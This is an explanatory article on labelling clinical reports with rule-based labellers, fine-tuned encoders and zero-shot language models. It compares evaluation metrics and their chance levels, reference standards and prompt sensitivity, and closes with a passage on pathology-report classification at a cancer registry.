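# Zero-shot and fine-tuned language models for labelling clinical reports

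## What is report labelling, and how is a labeller scored?

Report labelling is the task of assigning categories from a fixed list to a free-text clinical report, according to what the report says. A radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and dictates a few sentences. A labeller, which may be a set of hand-written rules or a language model, turns those sentences into entries in a table. Take this invented report:

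> Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Patchy opacity at the right base, which may represent pneumonia.

Work on chest radiographs commonly allows four values for each finding: positive, negative, uncertain, and blank for a finding that the radiologist did not mention. The report above should receive these labels:

| Finding | Label | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | positive | "Small left pleural effusion" |
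| Lung opacity | positive | "Patchy opacity" |
| Pneumothorax (air between lung and chest wall) | negative | "No pneumothorax" |
| Pneumonia | uncertain | "may represent pneumonia" |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | blank | none |
| Fracture | blank | none |

A keyword search would mark both pneumothorax and pneumonia as present, since both words occur. Much of the difficulty comes from negation and hedging like this. Researchers use the labels mainly to train image models and to assemble groups of patients for studies, and hospitals use them to monitor quality of care.

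### From keyword rules to written instructions

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule-based labeller built to annotate 224,316 chest radiographs from Stanford Hospital with 14 labels. The labeller first searches the Impression, the summary section of the report, for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then checks each mention against rules about the grammar of the sentence, starting with one set for uncertainty, then one for negation, then a second set for uncertainty. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive. Some uncertainty rules run before the negation rules because the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would otherwise trigger a negation rule. Finally, the labeller merges the mentions of each finding. It labels the finding positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain,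 and negative if all its mentions are negated.

Irvin and colleagues tested the rules on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled. The rules' average F1 score (defined below; 1 is perfect) was 0.948 for detecting that a finding was mentioned, 0.899 for negation and 0.770 for uncertainty.

Rule-based labellers fail on phrasing that nobody foresaw. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, found that the CheXpert labeller marked a fracture as present in a report that said "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", and that it missed the misspelling "cariomegaly". They replaced it with a fine-tuned encoder.

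A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets these weights by making the model predict words in a large body of text, which needs no annotation. Medical pretraining does the same with biomedical papers, clinical notes or reports, either from scratch or after general pretraining. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) describes the two relevant families of model. An encoder, such as BERT, learns by filling in masked words. It turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not write answers. A generative model, such as those in the GPT family, learns to continue a text one word at a time, so it can answer a written request.

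Developers usually get labels from an encoder by adding a classification head, a small final layer that converts the encoder's output vector into a score for each label. The head starts with random weights, so its first outputs are meaningless. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task, gives the head useful weights and normally adjusts the encoder too.

Smit and colleagues built CheXbert by putting 14 such heads on a BERT encoder with medical pretraining and training it in two rounds. The first round used labels that the CheXpert rules had produced for about 190,000 reports. The second used 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, plus paraphrases that the team made by machine-translating each report into German and back. On 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital, CheXbert reached an F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the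 CheXpert rules and 0.805 for a radiologist. To measure the effect of fine-tuning the encoder, the team also trained a general-purpose BERT on only the radiologists' labels. It scored 0.286 when they froze the encoder and trained only the heads, and 0.705 when they trained all the weights.

CheXbert still depended on labelled reports, and a hospital that wanted a different list of findings would have needed new labelled reports. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that, until recently, turning reports into labels required training a language model for each use. Generative models changed this once developers added instruction tuning, which means training a model on many written requests and answers so that it follows new requests. The user now lists the findings and permitted values in a prompt, pastes in the report and asks for the labels.

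Such use is zero-shot if the model has seen no labelled example of the task, either in training or in the prompt. Encoders can also produce zero-shot labels, by less direct routes. It is few-shot if the prompt contains a few labelled examples. For example, *Radiology Report Annotation Using Generative Large Language Models* describes a few-shot prompt with a single worked example. The primer *Decoding large language models for radiology* distinguishes fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, from prompting, which does not, though people sometimes call prompting "fine-tuning".

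*Who labels best?* (Fink, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) compared rules and prompts on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung). The zero-shot prompt defined each of 14 fields and listed the permitted answers. The best generative models scored an F1 of 0.98, and the exact-match rules scored 0.81. The radiologists had written these reports in a structured template, which probably makes them easier to label than free prose, so the models may score below 0.98 on unstructured reports.

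Encoders are still used alongside prompting. Of 65 studies published up to the third quarter of 2024, Sakai and Lam counted 35 that fine-tuned a model and 17 that relied on prompts. Some teams combine the two approaches. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes CheX-GPT, for which GPT-4 labelled the reports and a small BERT encoder then learned from those labels. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) applied a similar method and extended the list of findings from 13 to 76.

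### The measures and their chance levels

Researchers often reduce the labels to yes or no by counting "blank" as "negative" and treating uncertain cases as either positive or negative. Each report then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) and true negatives (TN) are the reports the labeller gets right. A false positive (FP) is a report it wrongly marks as positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive report it misses.

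A score means little unless it is compared with its chance level, which is the score a labeller would get if it ignored the report. In the table below, *b* is the share of reports that are truly positive, and *q* is the share that such a labeller marks as positive at random. If *q* is 0 or 1, the labeller always gives the same answer.

| Measure | Formula | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all reports | *bq* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*); at best, the share of the commoner class |
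| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | *q* |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 1 − *q* |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | *b* |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 2*bq* / (*b* + *q*); at best 2*b* / (1 + *b*) |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | probability that a random positive report gets a higher score than a random negative one | 0.5 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the separate F1 scores | average of their chance levels |
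| Micro-F1 | F1 formula applied to TP, FP and FN summed over all findings | as for F1, with *b* averaged over the findings, if *q* is the same for all |

Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports, or 5%, are positive for pneumothorax. The first labeller below has some skill and the other two have none:

| Labeller | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
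|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 40 of the 50, with 40 false alarms | 40 | 40 | 10 | 910 | 95% | 80% | 88% | 0.62 |
| Always answers "absent" | 0 | 0 | 50 | 950 | 95% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Always answers "present" | 50 | 950 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 100% | 50% | 0.10 |

The labeller that finds most of the cases has the same accuracy as the one that finds none. A milder form of this effect appears in real data from the study by Fink and colleagues, where eight radiologists transcribed the fields with 99.5% accuracy but an F1 of 0.92. *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) reports a simulation in which accuracy became more distorted the more one class dominated, while balanced accuracy and macro-F1 remained stable.

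F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so it is low whenever either of them is low. Its weakness is that its chance level rises with the prevalence of the finding. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a labeller with no information gets its highest expected F1 by marking every report as positive. In the CheXpert training data, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and 56.4% for support devices (tubes, lines, pacemakers), so marking every report as positive would score about 0.05 on pneumonia and 0.72 on support devices. An F1 of 0.6 would therefore be well above chance for pneumonia but below it for support devices.

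*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) advises against using F1 at all. F1 ignores true negatives, and its value depends on which of the two classes is called positive. Of the 32 measures reviewed, it was the only one that met neither of the paper's two criteria for a good measure. But papers on report labelling use F1 constantly, so readers need to know how to interpret it.

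Macro- and micro-averaging can give the same labeller very different scores. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 reports mention an effusion and 40 mention a fracture. The labeller finds 380 of the effusions with 20 false alarms, an F1 of 0.95, but only 8 of the fractures with 32 false alarms, an F1 of 0.20. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these two scores, 0.58. Micro-F1 is calculated from the pooled counts and comes to 0.88, because effusions are ten times as common as fractures.

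Studies also differ in what they average to get macro-F1. Some average the positive-class F1 over the findings, while others treat "present" and "absent" as two classes of one finding and average over those. With the second method, the labeller that always answers "absent" in the pneumothorax example scores 0.49, although it detects no cases. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that with *n* mutually exclusive classes the chance level of macro-F1 is at most 1/*n*. In this setting, balanced accuracy, which for several classes is the average of their recalls, has a chance level of exactly 1/*n*, and micro-F1 equals accuracy. Opitz also describes a second formula called macro-F1, which takes the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same predictions.

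To get CheXbert's 0.798, Smit and colleagues computed F1 three times for each finding, treating positive, negative and uncertain in turn as the class to detect. They averaged the three scores, weighting each by the number of reports in its class, and then averaged over the 14 findings. The result can fairly be compared with the score for the CheXpert rules, which they calculated in the same way, but not with an F1 for positive findings alone.

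AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs a numerical score for each report instead of a yes or no. It measures how well the scores rank positive reports above negative ones, and a value below 0.5 means that they tend to rank negative reports higher. Prevalence as such does not affect AUROC, which is why Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*. A good AUROC does not guarantee usable labels, because AUROC does not assess the cut-off that turns scores into labels. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, though at any ordinary cut-off the model would then miss nearly every case.

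### Agreement with the text and agreement with the image

All these measures compare the labeller with a reference standard, a set of labels that usually comes from experts. It matters a great deal whether the experts read the reports or looked at the X-rays. Irvin and colleagues made both kinds of standard. To test their labeller, they had two radiologists read 1,000 reports. To test image models, they had radiologists look at the X-rays from 500 of the same studies and used the majority vote of five of them as the standard.

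*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared a radiologist's labels for those 500 reports with the labels from the images. Scored against the image labels, the report labels had an average F1 of only 0.470 to 0.561, depending on whether uncertain labels counted as wrong or right. F1 was highest for support devices, at 0.863, and at most 0.463 for cardiomegaly.

A radiologist who reviewed the disagreements found several causes. Someone who writes "decreased pulmonary edema" has seen the earlier films, while a reader with only one image may see no edema. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often do not mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed. The instructions also differed, and report readers left a broad category such as lung opacity blank if they had already marked a more specific one. A few reports were also wrong.

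The gap between report labels and image labels remains even when radiologists agree closely on what the reports say. Fytas and colleagues had two radiologists label 650 studies from Cambridge twice, once from the image alone and once from the report alone. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the four findings common enough to analyse, the two radiologists' report labels agreed closely, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.94, but their image labels agreed much less, with kappas from 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) to 0.67 for pleural effusion. For consolidation, where air spaces in the lung have filled with fluid or other material, kappa was 0.94 between the two radiologists' report labels but about 0.22 between report and image labels. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positives in the image labels were negative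 in the report labels, and 40% of the positives in the report labels were negative in the image labels.

A labeller can match the radiologist's text almost perfectly and still often disagree with the image. A better language model cannot fix this, because the text often lacks the information. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) gives an example from knee MRI. Of 12 reports on knees in which experts saw a Baker's cyst (a fluid-filled swelling behind the knee), 3 state that there is no cyst, so the only correct label for those 3 reports is "negative".

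A report-based standard is the right one for report labelling, because an image-based standard would count the radiologist's omissions as the labeller's errors. Fink and colleagues state explicitly that their standard describes the text and not the diagnosis. Against such a standard, an F1 of 0.95 for pneumonia measures how well the labels match the reports, combining precision and sensitivity. A department could easily misread it as meaning that the labeller finds 95% of pneumonias.

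A text-based standard also has to specify which sections of the report it covers. When Fytas and colleagues labelled the Findings and Impression sections of the same MIMIC-CXR reports separately, the two sets of labels agreed with an average kappa of 0.31. A labeller that uses the whole report will appear less accurate than it is when scored against a standard that covers only the Impression.

Scoring a labeller against a public dataset can also mislead, because the dataset's labels often come from an older automatic labeller. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the public labels of 120 MIMIC-CXR images and disagreed with 58 and 49 of them respectively. The reports behind the disputed labels supported the radiologists in 61 cases and the public label in 8. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived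 Labels* (2026) found the same pattern in chest CT. Radiologists reviewed 100 disagreements between GPT-5.4 and a public dataset's existing labels, and judged GPT-5.4 alone to be right in 72 and the existing label alone in 25. If the existing labels had been the reference standard, all 72 would have counted as errors by GPT-5.4.

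## How can a pretrained model assign a label it was never trained to assign?

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict words, not to assign labels such as "pneumothorax: negative". To get labels without labelled reports, a user has to turn labelling into a computation the model can already do. Researchers call several methods of doing this "zero-shot", and these methods behave so differently that a zero-shot score is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

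The five procedures below are easiest to compare on a single invented sentence:

> Small left pleural effusion without pneumothorax.

The correct labels are positive for pleural effusion and negative for pneumothorax. The sentence names both findings, so a procedure that only identifies what the sentence is about will mislabel pneumothorax.

### An untrained classification head

An encoder turns the sentence *x* into a vector *h*, often of 768 or 1,024 numbers. A classification head for pneumothorax consists of a second vector *w* of the same length and a single number *a*. It computes

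*p*(positive | *x*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *a*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The product *w* · *h* multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The labeller assigns the label "positive" if that number is above 0.5.

Before fine-tuning, *w* is random and *a* is usually zero. Suppose the random draw gives *w* · *h* = 0.3 for the example sentence. Then *p* is 0.57 and the label is "positive". The opposite draw, −*w*, was just as likely and would have given 0.43 and the label "negative", so the label carries no information about pneumothorax.

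The same argument applies to the expected score on a whole test set. Replacing *w* with −*w* swaps every label, so a sensitivity of 0.7 becomes 0.3, a specificity of 0.4 becomes 0.6, and balanced accuracy goes from 0.55 to 0.45. Since the two draws are equally likely, expected balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5 however good the encoder is, and so is expected AUROC. A single draw can score well above or below 0.5 by chance, so one run with an untrained head is no evidence of how much medicine the encoder has learned.

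For this reason, zero-shot work with encoders has usually reused a head from earlier training, as Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) explain in *It's All in The [MASK]*. Another option is to compare vectors directly, without a head.

### Similarity to the name of the label

The user can instead run the encoder twice, once on the sentence and once on the name of the label, and compare the two vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

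*s*(*x*, *k*) = *h*(*x*) · *h*(*k*) / (|*h*(*x*)| |*h*(*k*)|)

Here *k* is the text of a label and |*h*| is the length of the vector *h*. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the example sentence, the candidate texts might be "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax", and the labeller picks whichever scores higher. An encoder produces one vector per token (a word or a piece of a word), so the user has to decide how to get a single vector for the sentence, for instance by averaging.

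A plain encoder has not been trained to make this comparison. It was pretrained to guess missing words, which does not require a report and its correct label to have similar vectors. In *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), three plain encoders had average macro-F1 scores of only 0.27 to 0.30 across 22 English datasets, none of them clinical, that covered sentiment, topic, intent and emotion. They scored 0.34 to 0.38 on the six sentiment datasets, five of which have two classes. A labeller that always gives the same answer scores 0.33 on two equally common classes.

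Developers can teach the comparison through contrastive learning. They show the model matching and non-matching pairs of texts and adjust its weights so that the matching pairs get higher similarity. Models trained this way, usually called embedding models, scored between 0.37 and 0.62 in Aarab's test. Medical versions include SapBERT and BioLORD, whose developers used the terms in UMLS, a very large medical vocabulary. *RadEval* (2025) describes a contrastively trained encoder for radiology reports, which the team tested by searching for reports that share a label with a given report. Copying labels from the retrieved reports would not be zero-shot, because those reports would need to be labelled already.

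Negation is the main difficulty for similarity methods in radiology. "Pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" share their most distinctive word and appear in similar contexts, so a plain encoder is unlikely to place them far apart. In *Extracting and Encoding*, Messina, Vidal and colleagues (2024) tested medical encoders with sets of three statements from or about chest X-ray reports: an anchor, a statement that should be close to it, and one that should be further away. They counted how often the encoder ranked the two correctly, where chance would give 50%.

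| Encoder | Triplets built from paraphrases of observations | Triplets that ChatGPT wrote to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 75.3% | 52.0% |
| PubMedBERT | 90.1% | 60.3% |
| BioClinicalBERT | 92.2% | 60.1% |

These encoders represent what a sentence is about, but they are not much better than guessing at fine distinctions. In a second test, Messina and colleagues ranked radiologist-annotated sentences by their similarity to one another. Among the 100 sentences closest to a given sentence, an average of 8.6 contradicted it with BioClinicalBERT and 12.2 with BioLinkBERT.

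Negation is also extremely common in clinical reports. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) reports that negated terms dominate its dataset of medical reports, and that radiologists express absence with words such as "resolved" and "removed" as well as "no". Generative models can have similar trouble when asked for a similarity score. In a small experiment in *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), four models with 7 or 8 billion weights rated the similarity of pairs of reports out of 10. Some pairs were identical and others differed by one negation. Llama 3.1, the best of the four, still tended to rate the negated pairs as too similar.

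### Filling in a missing word

The third procedure uses the one skill that pretraining did give an encoder. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) defines its two ingredients. A pattern *P* rewrites the input as a text with exactly one blank, and a verbalizer *v* assigns each label a word that could fill the blank. For the example sentence, the pattern could produce:

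> Small left pleural effusion without pneumothorax. Pneumothorax is ____.

The verbalizer could map "positive" to "present" and "negative" to "absent". The encoder gives every word in its vocabulary a score *m* for the blank, and the labeller compares the scores of the label words alone:

*p*(*k* | *x*) = e^*m*(*v*(*k*)) / Σ_*j* e^*m*(*v*(*j*))

This method needs no training beyond pretraining. But the model learned in pretraining how likely a word is in a given place, and that depends on more than the facts in the report. If "present" followed "pneumothorax is" much more often than "absent" did in the pretraining text, the score will be biased towards "present" even for a report that rules pneumothorax out.

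In *HealthPrompt*, Sivarajkumar and Wang (2022) tried the procedure on 347 patient notes from MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive care records, with ten categories such as depression, dementia and advanced heart disease. The notes averaged about 7,650 tokens and BERT can take only 512, so they split each note into chunks, labelled every chunk and gave the note the most frequent label among its chunks. Without any fine-tuning, Clinical BERT reached an F1 of 0.86 when the words after the note were "____ type of disease", but only 0.72 when they were "This effects ____" [sic]. The same change lowered the general-purpose BERT's F1 from 0.73 to 0.43.

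The F1 of 0.86 is high for an encoder without task training, but probably overstates how well the procedure would work on radiology reports. Sivarajkumar and Wang's task was to choose which of ten conditions a long note was about, and "absent" was never a possible answer. They also chose the best template using results on the same 347 notes. Clinical BERT's pretraining text included MIMIC notes, possibly some of these.

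Clavié and colleagues point out that results from this procedure also vary significantly with the choice of label word, even between words with similar meanings. To address this, they trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder with 395 million weights, on 20 million examples from FLAN, a collection of hundreds of datasets that its creators had rewritten as instructions. Each example had a one-token answer for the model to fill in. When no single word could serve as the answer, the text listed lettered options and the model filled in a letter. The trained encoder beat earlier zero-shot encoders on two of three classification tasks. Older encoders did noticeably worse after the same training, which Clavié and colleagues attribute mainly to their smaller and less varied pretraining data.

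### Testing whether the report entails the label

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or leave it open, which the field calls "neutral". To use an NLI model as a labeller, the user supplies the report as the premise and writes the label as a hypothesis:

> Premise: Small left pleural effusion without pneumothorax.
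> Hypothesis: There is a pneumothorax.

The model gives the pair three scores, *E* for entailment, *N* for neutral and *C* for contradiction. A yes-or-no label comes from two of them:

*p*(positive | *x*) = e^*E* / (e^*E* + e^*C*)

To pick one finding from a list, the user writes a hypothesis for each finding and chooses the finding whose hypothesis has the highest *E*. In the example, a good model would return contradiction for the pneumothorax hypothesis and entailment for "There is a pleural effusion."

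The three answers fit radiology labels fairly well, except for hedged findings. Entailment corresponds to "positive", contradiction to "negative", and neutral to a finding the report leaves out. But "may represent pneumonia" neither entails nor contradicts pneumonia, so it would be labelled neutral, the same as a report that never mentions pneumonia.

NLI models learn the comparison from sentence pairs that people have marked as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The procedure therefore needs labelled data, but none of it has to be reports labelled with findings. The contradiction pairs also give the model direct practice with negation. In Aarab's results, the same encoders scored higher after NLI training. BERT-large went from 0.30 by plain similarity to 0.53 by inference, and DeBERTa-v3-large went from 0.27 to between 0.59 and 0.60, depending on the training objective.

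An inference model trained on medical text may still perform poorly on radiology reports. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, trained a BERT model on about 13,000 sentence pairs from MedNLI, a medical inference dataset. It correctly labelled 80.9% of MedNLI's test pairs but only 53.3% of 480 sentence pairs from chest X-ray reports. They then added 6,000 radiology pairs to the training data, which they had labelled automatically with rules. One rule marked a pair as a contradiction if one sentence negated the other and the medical terms matched. Accuracy on the chest X-ray pairs rose to 77.8%.

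A generative model can do the same task if the prompt contains both sentences and asks for one of the three answers. *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology* (2023) reports that GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, beat a model adapted to radiology by 10% in macro-F1 on Miura and colleagues' radiology test. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) found GPT-4o about level with a specialised radiology inference model on 480 pairs. The specialised model had higher accuracy (0.800 against 0.775, a difference of 12 pairs), and GPT-4o had higher macro-F1 (0.780 against 0.758).

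### Prompting a generative model

In the multiple-choice version of prompting, the user writes a text in which the next token ought to be the answer:

> Small left pleural effusion without pneumothorax. Is there a pneumothorax? (A) yes (B) no. Answer: (

The labeller looks only at the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted letters:

*p*(*k* | *x*) = *P*(letter of *k* | prompt) / Σ_*j* *P*(letter of *j* | prompt)

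One method gives each label a letter and picks the letter with the highest probability under the model. This always returns a valid label, even if every letter had a low probability. In free prompting, the model writes its answer in words and a script searches the answer for a label. This works with commercial models whose probabilities are not available, and the model can write out its reasoning first, but the answer may not contain a label.

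A model that has only been pretrained to continue text may well follow a question with another question or a discussion of the subject, because ordinary text often does. Instruction tuning trains it to respond with an answer from the list of labels.

*Leveraging pre-trained language models for mining microbiome-disease relationships* (Karkera, Acharya and Palaniappan, 2023) tested whether language models could read a passage from a research paper and classify the relationship between a microbe and a disease as positive, negative, related or none. Two biomedical generative models, BioGPT and BioMedLM, produced no usable output, either zero-shot or when the prompt included two worked examples for each label. GPT-3, a much larger general-purpose model, did return labels, but its F1 was only 0.50 zero-shot and 0.56 with the examples. After fine-tuning on labelled sentences, BioMedLM was among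 the best models in the study, with an F1 above 0.8.

BioMedLM evidently could learn the task but lacked training that connected a request to an answer. The passages came from papers and the labels had rather counterintuitive definitions, so the scores do not transfer to clinical reports. The failure to answer would probably occur with clinical reports too, because it has more to do with the form of the request than with the subject.

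Instruction tuning does not guarantee sensible labels either. In *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour (2023) prompted four instruction-tuned models on 13 biomedical and clinical tasks. On one task, sorting texts by the hallmarks of cancer they discuss, Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, labelled every text in the test set "evading growth suppressors". Its F1 was 0.01, which rose to 0.39 with five examples in the prompt. On MedNLI, which has three possible answers for each pair of sentences, Alpaca was right 33.5% of the time and Tk-Instruct 33.2%, about what guessing would achieve. Flan-UL2 reached 77.0% on the same pairs, and a fine-tuned PubMedBERT reached 83.8%. Flan-UL2 is the largest of the three open models, and its instruction tuning covered a broad range of tasks, possibly including some very similar to this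 one.

### The procedures on the same reports

Posada, Rueckert and colleagues (2024) ran three of the five procedures on the same texts in *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings*. They evaluated 53 models with 110 million to 13 billion weights, some of them only for text generation. For labelling, they used 11 encoders for similarity, 3 models for inference and 27 for multiple choice. One test set, MS-CXR, has 718 distinct passages from chest X-ray reports, each assigned to one of eight findings. The other has 2,074 medical transcriptions labelled by specialty. The table gives the best result for each procedure, next to the range across models in Aarab's test on general text.

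| Procedure | Chest X-ray passages, best macro-F1 (Posada and colleagues) | Transcriptions, best AUROC (Posada and colleagues) | General text, macro-F1 (Aarab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, with contrastive training | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.37–0.62 |
| Inference | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.49–0.60 |
| Multiple choice | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.28–0.67 |

With eight classes, chance level on the chest X-ray passages is at most 0.125, and the best model for each procedure scored far above it. The similarity score came from BioLORD. When the label was just the name of the finding, plain biomedical and clinical encoders scored at least 0.16 below SapBERT and BioLORD, at about 0.53 or lower. Putting the name in a sentence such as "This is an example of pneumothorax" could close that gap.

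Multiple choice came first on both test sets, but part of its lead may come from the models rather than the procedure. The best model on the chest passages, T0++, has 11 billion weights, while the best inference model has 355 million. There were also nine times as many multiple-choice models as inference models, each with a range of prompts, and the best of many attempts tends to score well partly by luck. The other two procedures ranked differently on the two test sets, with similarity beating inference on the transcriptions.

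Aarab's results include a fairer comparison of three Qwen3 models with 8 billion weights each. The embedding model scored 0.59 by similarity, and the instruction-tuned model scored 0.66 by multiple choice. The third model was a reranker, which search engines use to judge how relevant a document is to a query. It takes the text and the label description together, much as an inference model does, and it scored 0.72, the best result of all 38 models. Since the three models share a size and family, the differences must come mostly from the procedure and the training that goes with it. However, the comparison used no clinical text, and some of the public datasets may have been in the models' pretraining text.

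Instruction tuning made the biggest difference in Posada and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, raising a model's best F1 on the chest passages by an average of 0.44. T5 models without it, including versions further trained on clinical text, were among the ten worst models on both test sets. T0++ is also a T5 model, but it is instruction-tuned. The labeller considered only the permitted letters, so even the models without instruction tuning returned a valid label for every passage. BioGPT and BioMedLM probably produced no usable output because they lacked instruction tuning, but in these tests the same lack would lead to a score near chance.

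The chest passages are an easier test than most report labelling. Every passage belongs to one of the eight findings, and there is no option for a finding the radiologist has ruled out, so a labeller could score highly and still mark pneumothorax as present in the example sentence. A keyword search would also do well on the pneumothorax, edema and consolidation classes, where more than 90% of the passages contain the name of the class. For lung opacity, the figure is only 1.3%.

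Both comparisons also stop at models with 12 or 13 billion weights, because their purpose was to find models that run on modest hardware. They are a good guide to how the procedures differ, but not to how well the large commercial models of 2026 label reports.

### How much the wording matters

Posada and colleagues repeated their tests with different wordings, and the scores changed a lot. For similarity on the chest passages, putting the label name into a sentence changed F1 by −0.25 to +0.40, depending on the encoder, the sentence and the way of combining token vectors. The average change was +0.01. One version of BiomedBERT, an encoder pretrained on abstracts of biomedical papers, improved with every sentence they tried, while the BioLORD models got worse.

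Inference models were less sensitive to wording, but the hypothesis "The diagnosis is pneumothorax" still raised the best model's F1 by 0.07 compared with the bare label name, and "There is evidence of pneumothorax" lowered it by 0.03. A radiologist would probably not have predicted this, because the second sentence arguably describes better what a report label means.

Multiple choice was the most sensitive to the prompt. The share of models that beat chance on the chest passages rose from 25% to 85% with suitable prompts. The template (the layout and surrounding instructions) mattered much more than the wording of the question. The standard deviation of F1 averaged 0.11 across templates and 0.02 across rephrasings of the question within a template. No prompt was best for every model. One template asked which option "most strengthens the argument", a phrase more typical of reasoning tests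 than of radiology, and it worked badly for the T0 and LLaMA models. Labrak and colleagues also found their models sensitive to wording, and they reported the best of four runs for each task.

Because of this sensitivity, users need some labelled reports to tell a good prompt from a bad one, even though a zero-shot labeller can run without any. Posada and colleagues got their best scores by choosing among prompts based on their test-set results, as did Sivarajkumar and Wang. A user who wrote one reasonable prompt and kept it would usually have scored lower, and in the worst cases no better than chance.

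## How often do medical encoders score near chance before fine-tuning?

In studies that tested the same encoder before and after fine-tuning on clinical text, it usually scored near chance before and high afterwards. Most of these results come from one team at the British Columbia Cancer Registry. Most of the near-chance scores probably come from using an untrained classification head, which has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5 regardless of how much medical knowledge the encoder has. The low scores are therefore a good indication of how an encoder will perform if a hospital skips fine-tuning, but not of what it learned from medical pretraining.

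### Sorting pathology reports at a cancer registry

The British Columbia cancer registry receives about 855,000 pathology reports a year and has to find the "reportable" ones, which describe a tumour it must record. For example, a high-grade carcinoma in the pelvis is reportable, but a basal cell carcinoma on the eyebrow is not. Rule-based software flags about 127,000 reports a year as reportable, and staff had to read all of them to find the roughly 38,000 false alarms.

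In *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models*, Gondara, Simkin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two encoders, GatorTron and BlueBERT, on 40,000 flagged reports from 2021 to remove the false alarms. GatorTron's pretraining text included clinical notes on more than 2 million patients in Florida, and BlueBERT's consisted of clinical notes and abstracts of biomedical papers. The team tested both encoders, with and without fine-tuning, on 10,000 other reports from 2021, 20,000 from 2022 and 400 from 2023.

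The paper gives the share of each class that the encoder labelled correctly. The average of the two shares is the balanced accuracy:

| Encoder and test year | Untuned: non-reportable, reportable | Untuned balanced accuracy | Fine-tuned: non-reportable, reportable | Fine-tuned balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, 2021 | 0.99, 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.945 |
| GatorTron, 2022 | 0.10, 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.91, 0.97 | 0.94 |
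| GatorTron, 2023 | 0.65, 0.48 | 0.565 | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.965 |
| BlueBERT, 2021 | 0.71, 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.95 |
| BlueBERT, 2022 | 0.72, 0.27 | 0.495 | 0.94, 0.95 | 0.945 |
| BlueBERT, 2023 | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.955 |

The six untuned results average 0.504, almost exactly chance level. The fine-tuned results average 0.95.

Plain accuracy would be hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about what proportion of the test reports were reportable. It first says that the proportion is the same as among flagged reports, 65–70%, and then gives 35–37% for the three years. Untuned GatorTron's accuracy in 2021 would be about 0.65 if 35% of the reports were reportable and about 0.36 if 65% were, but its balanced accuracy is 0.505 in both cases.

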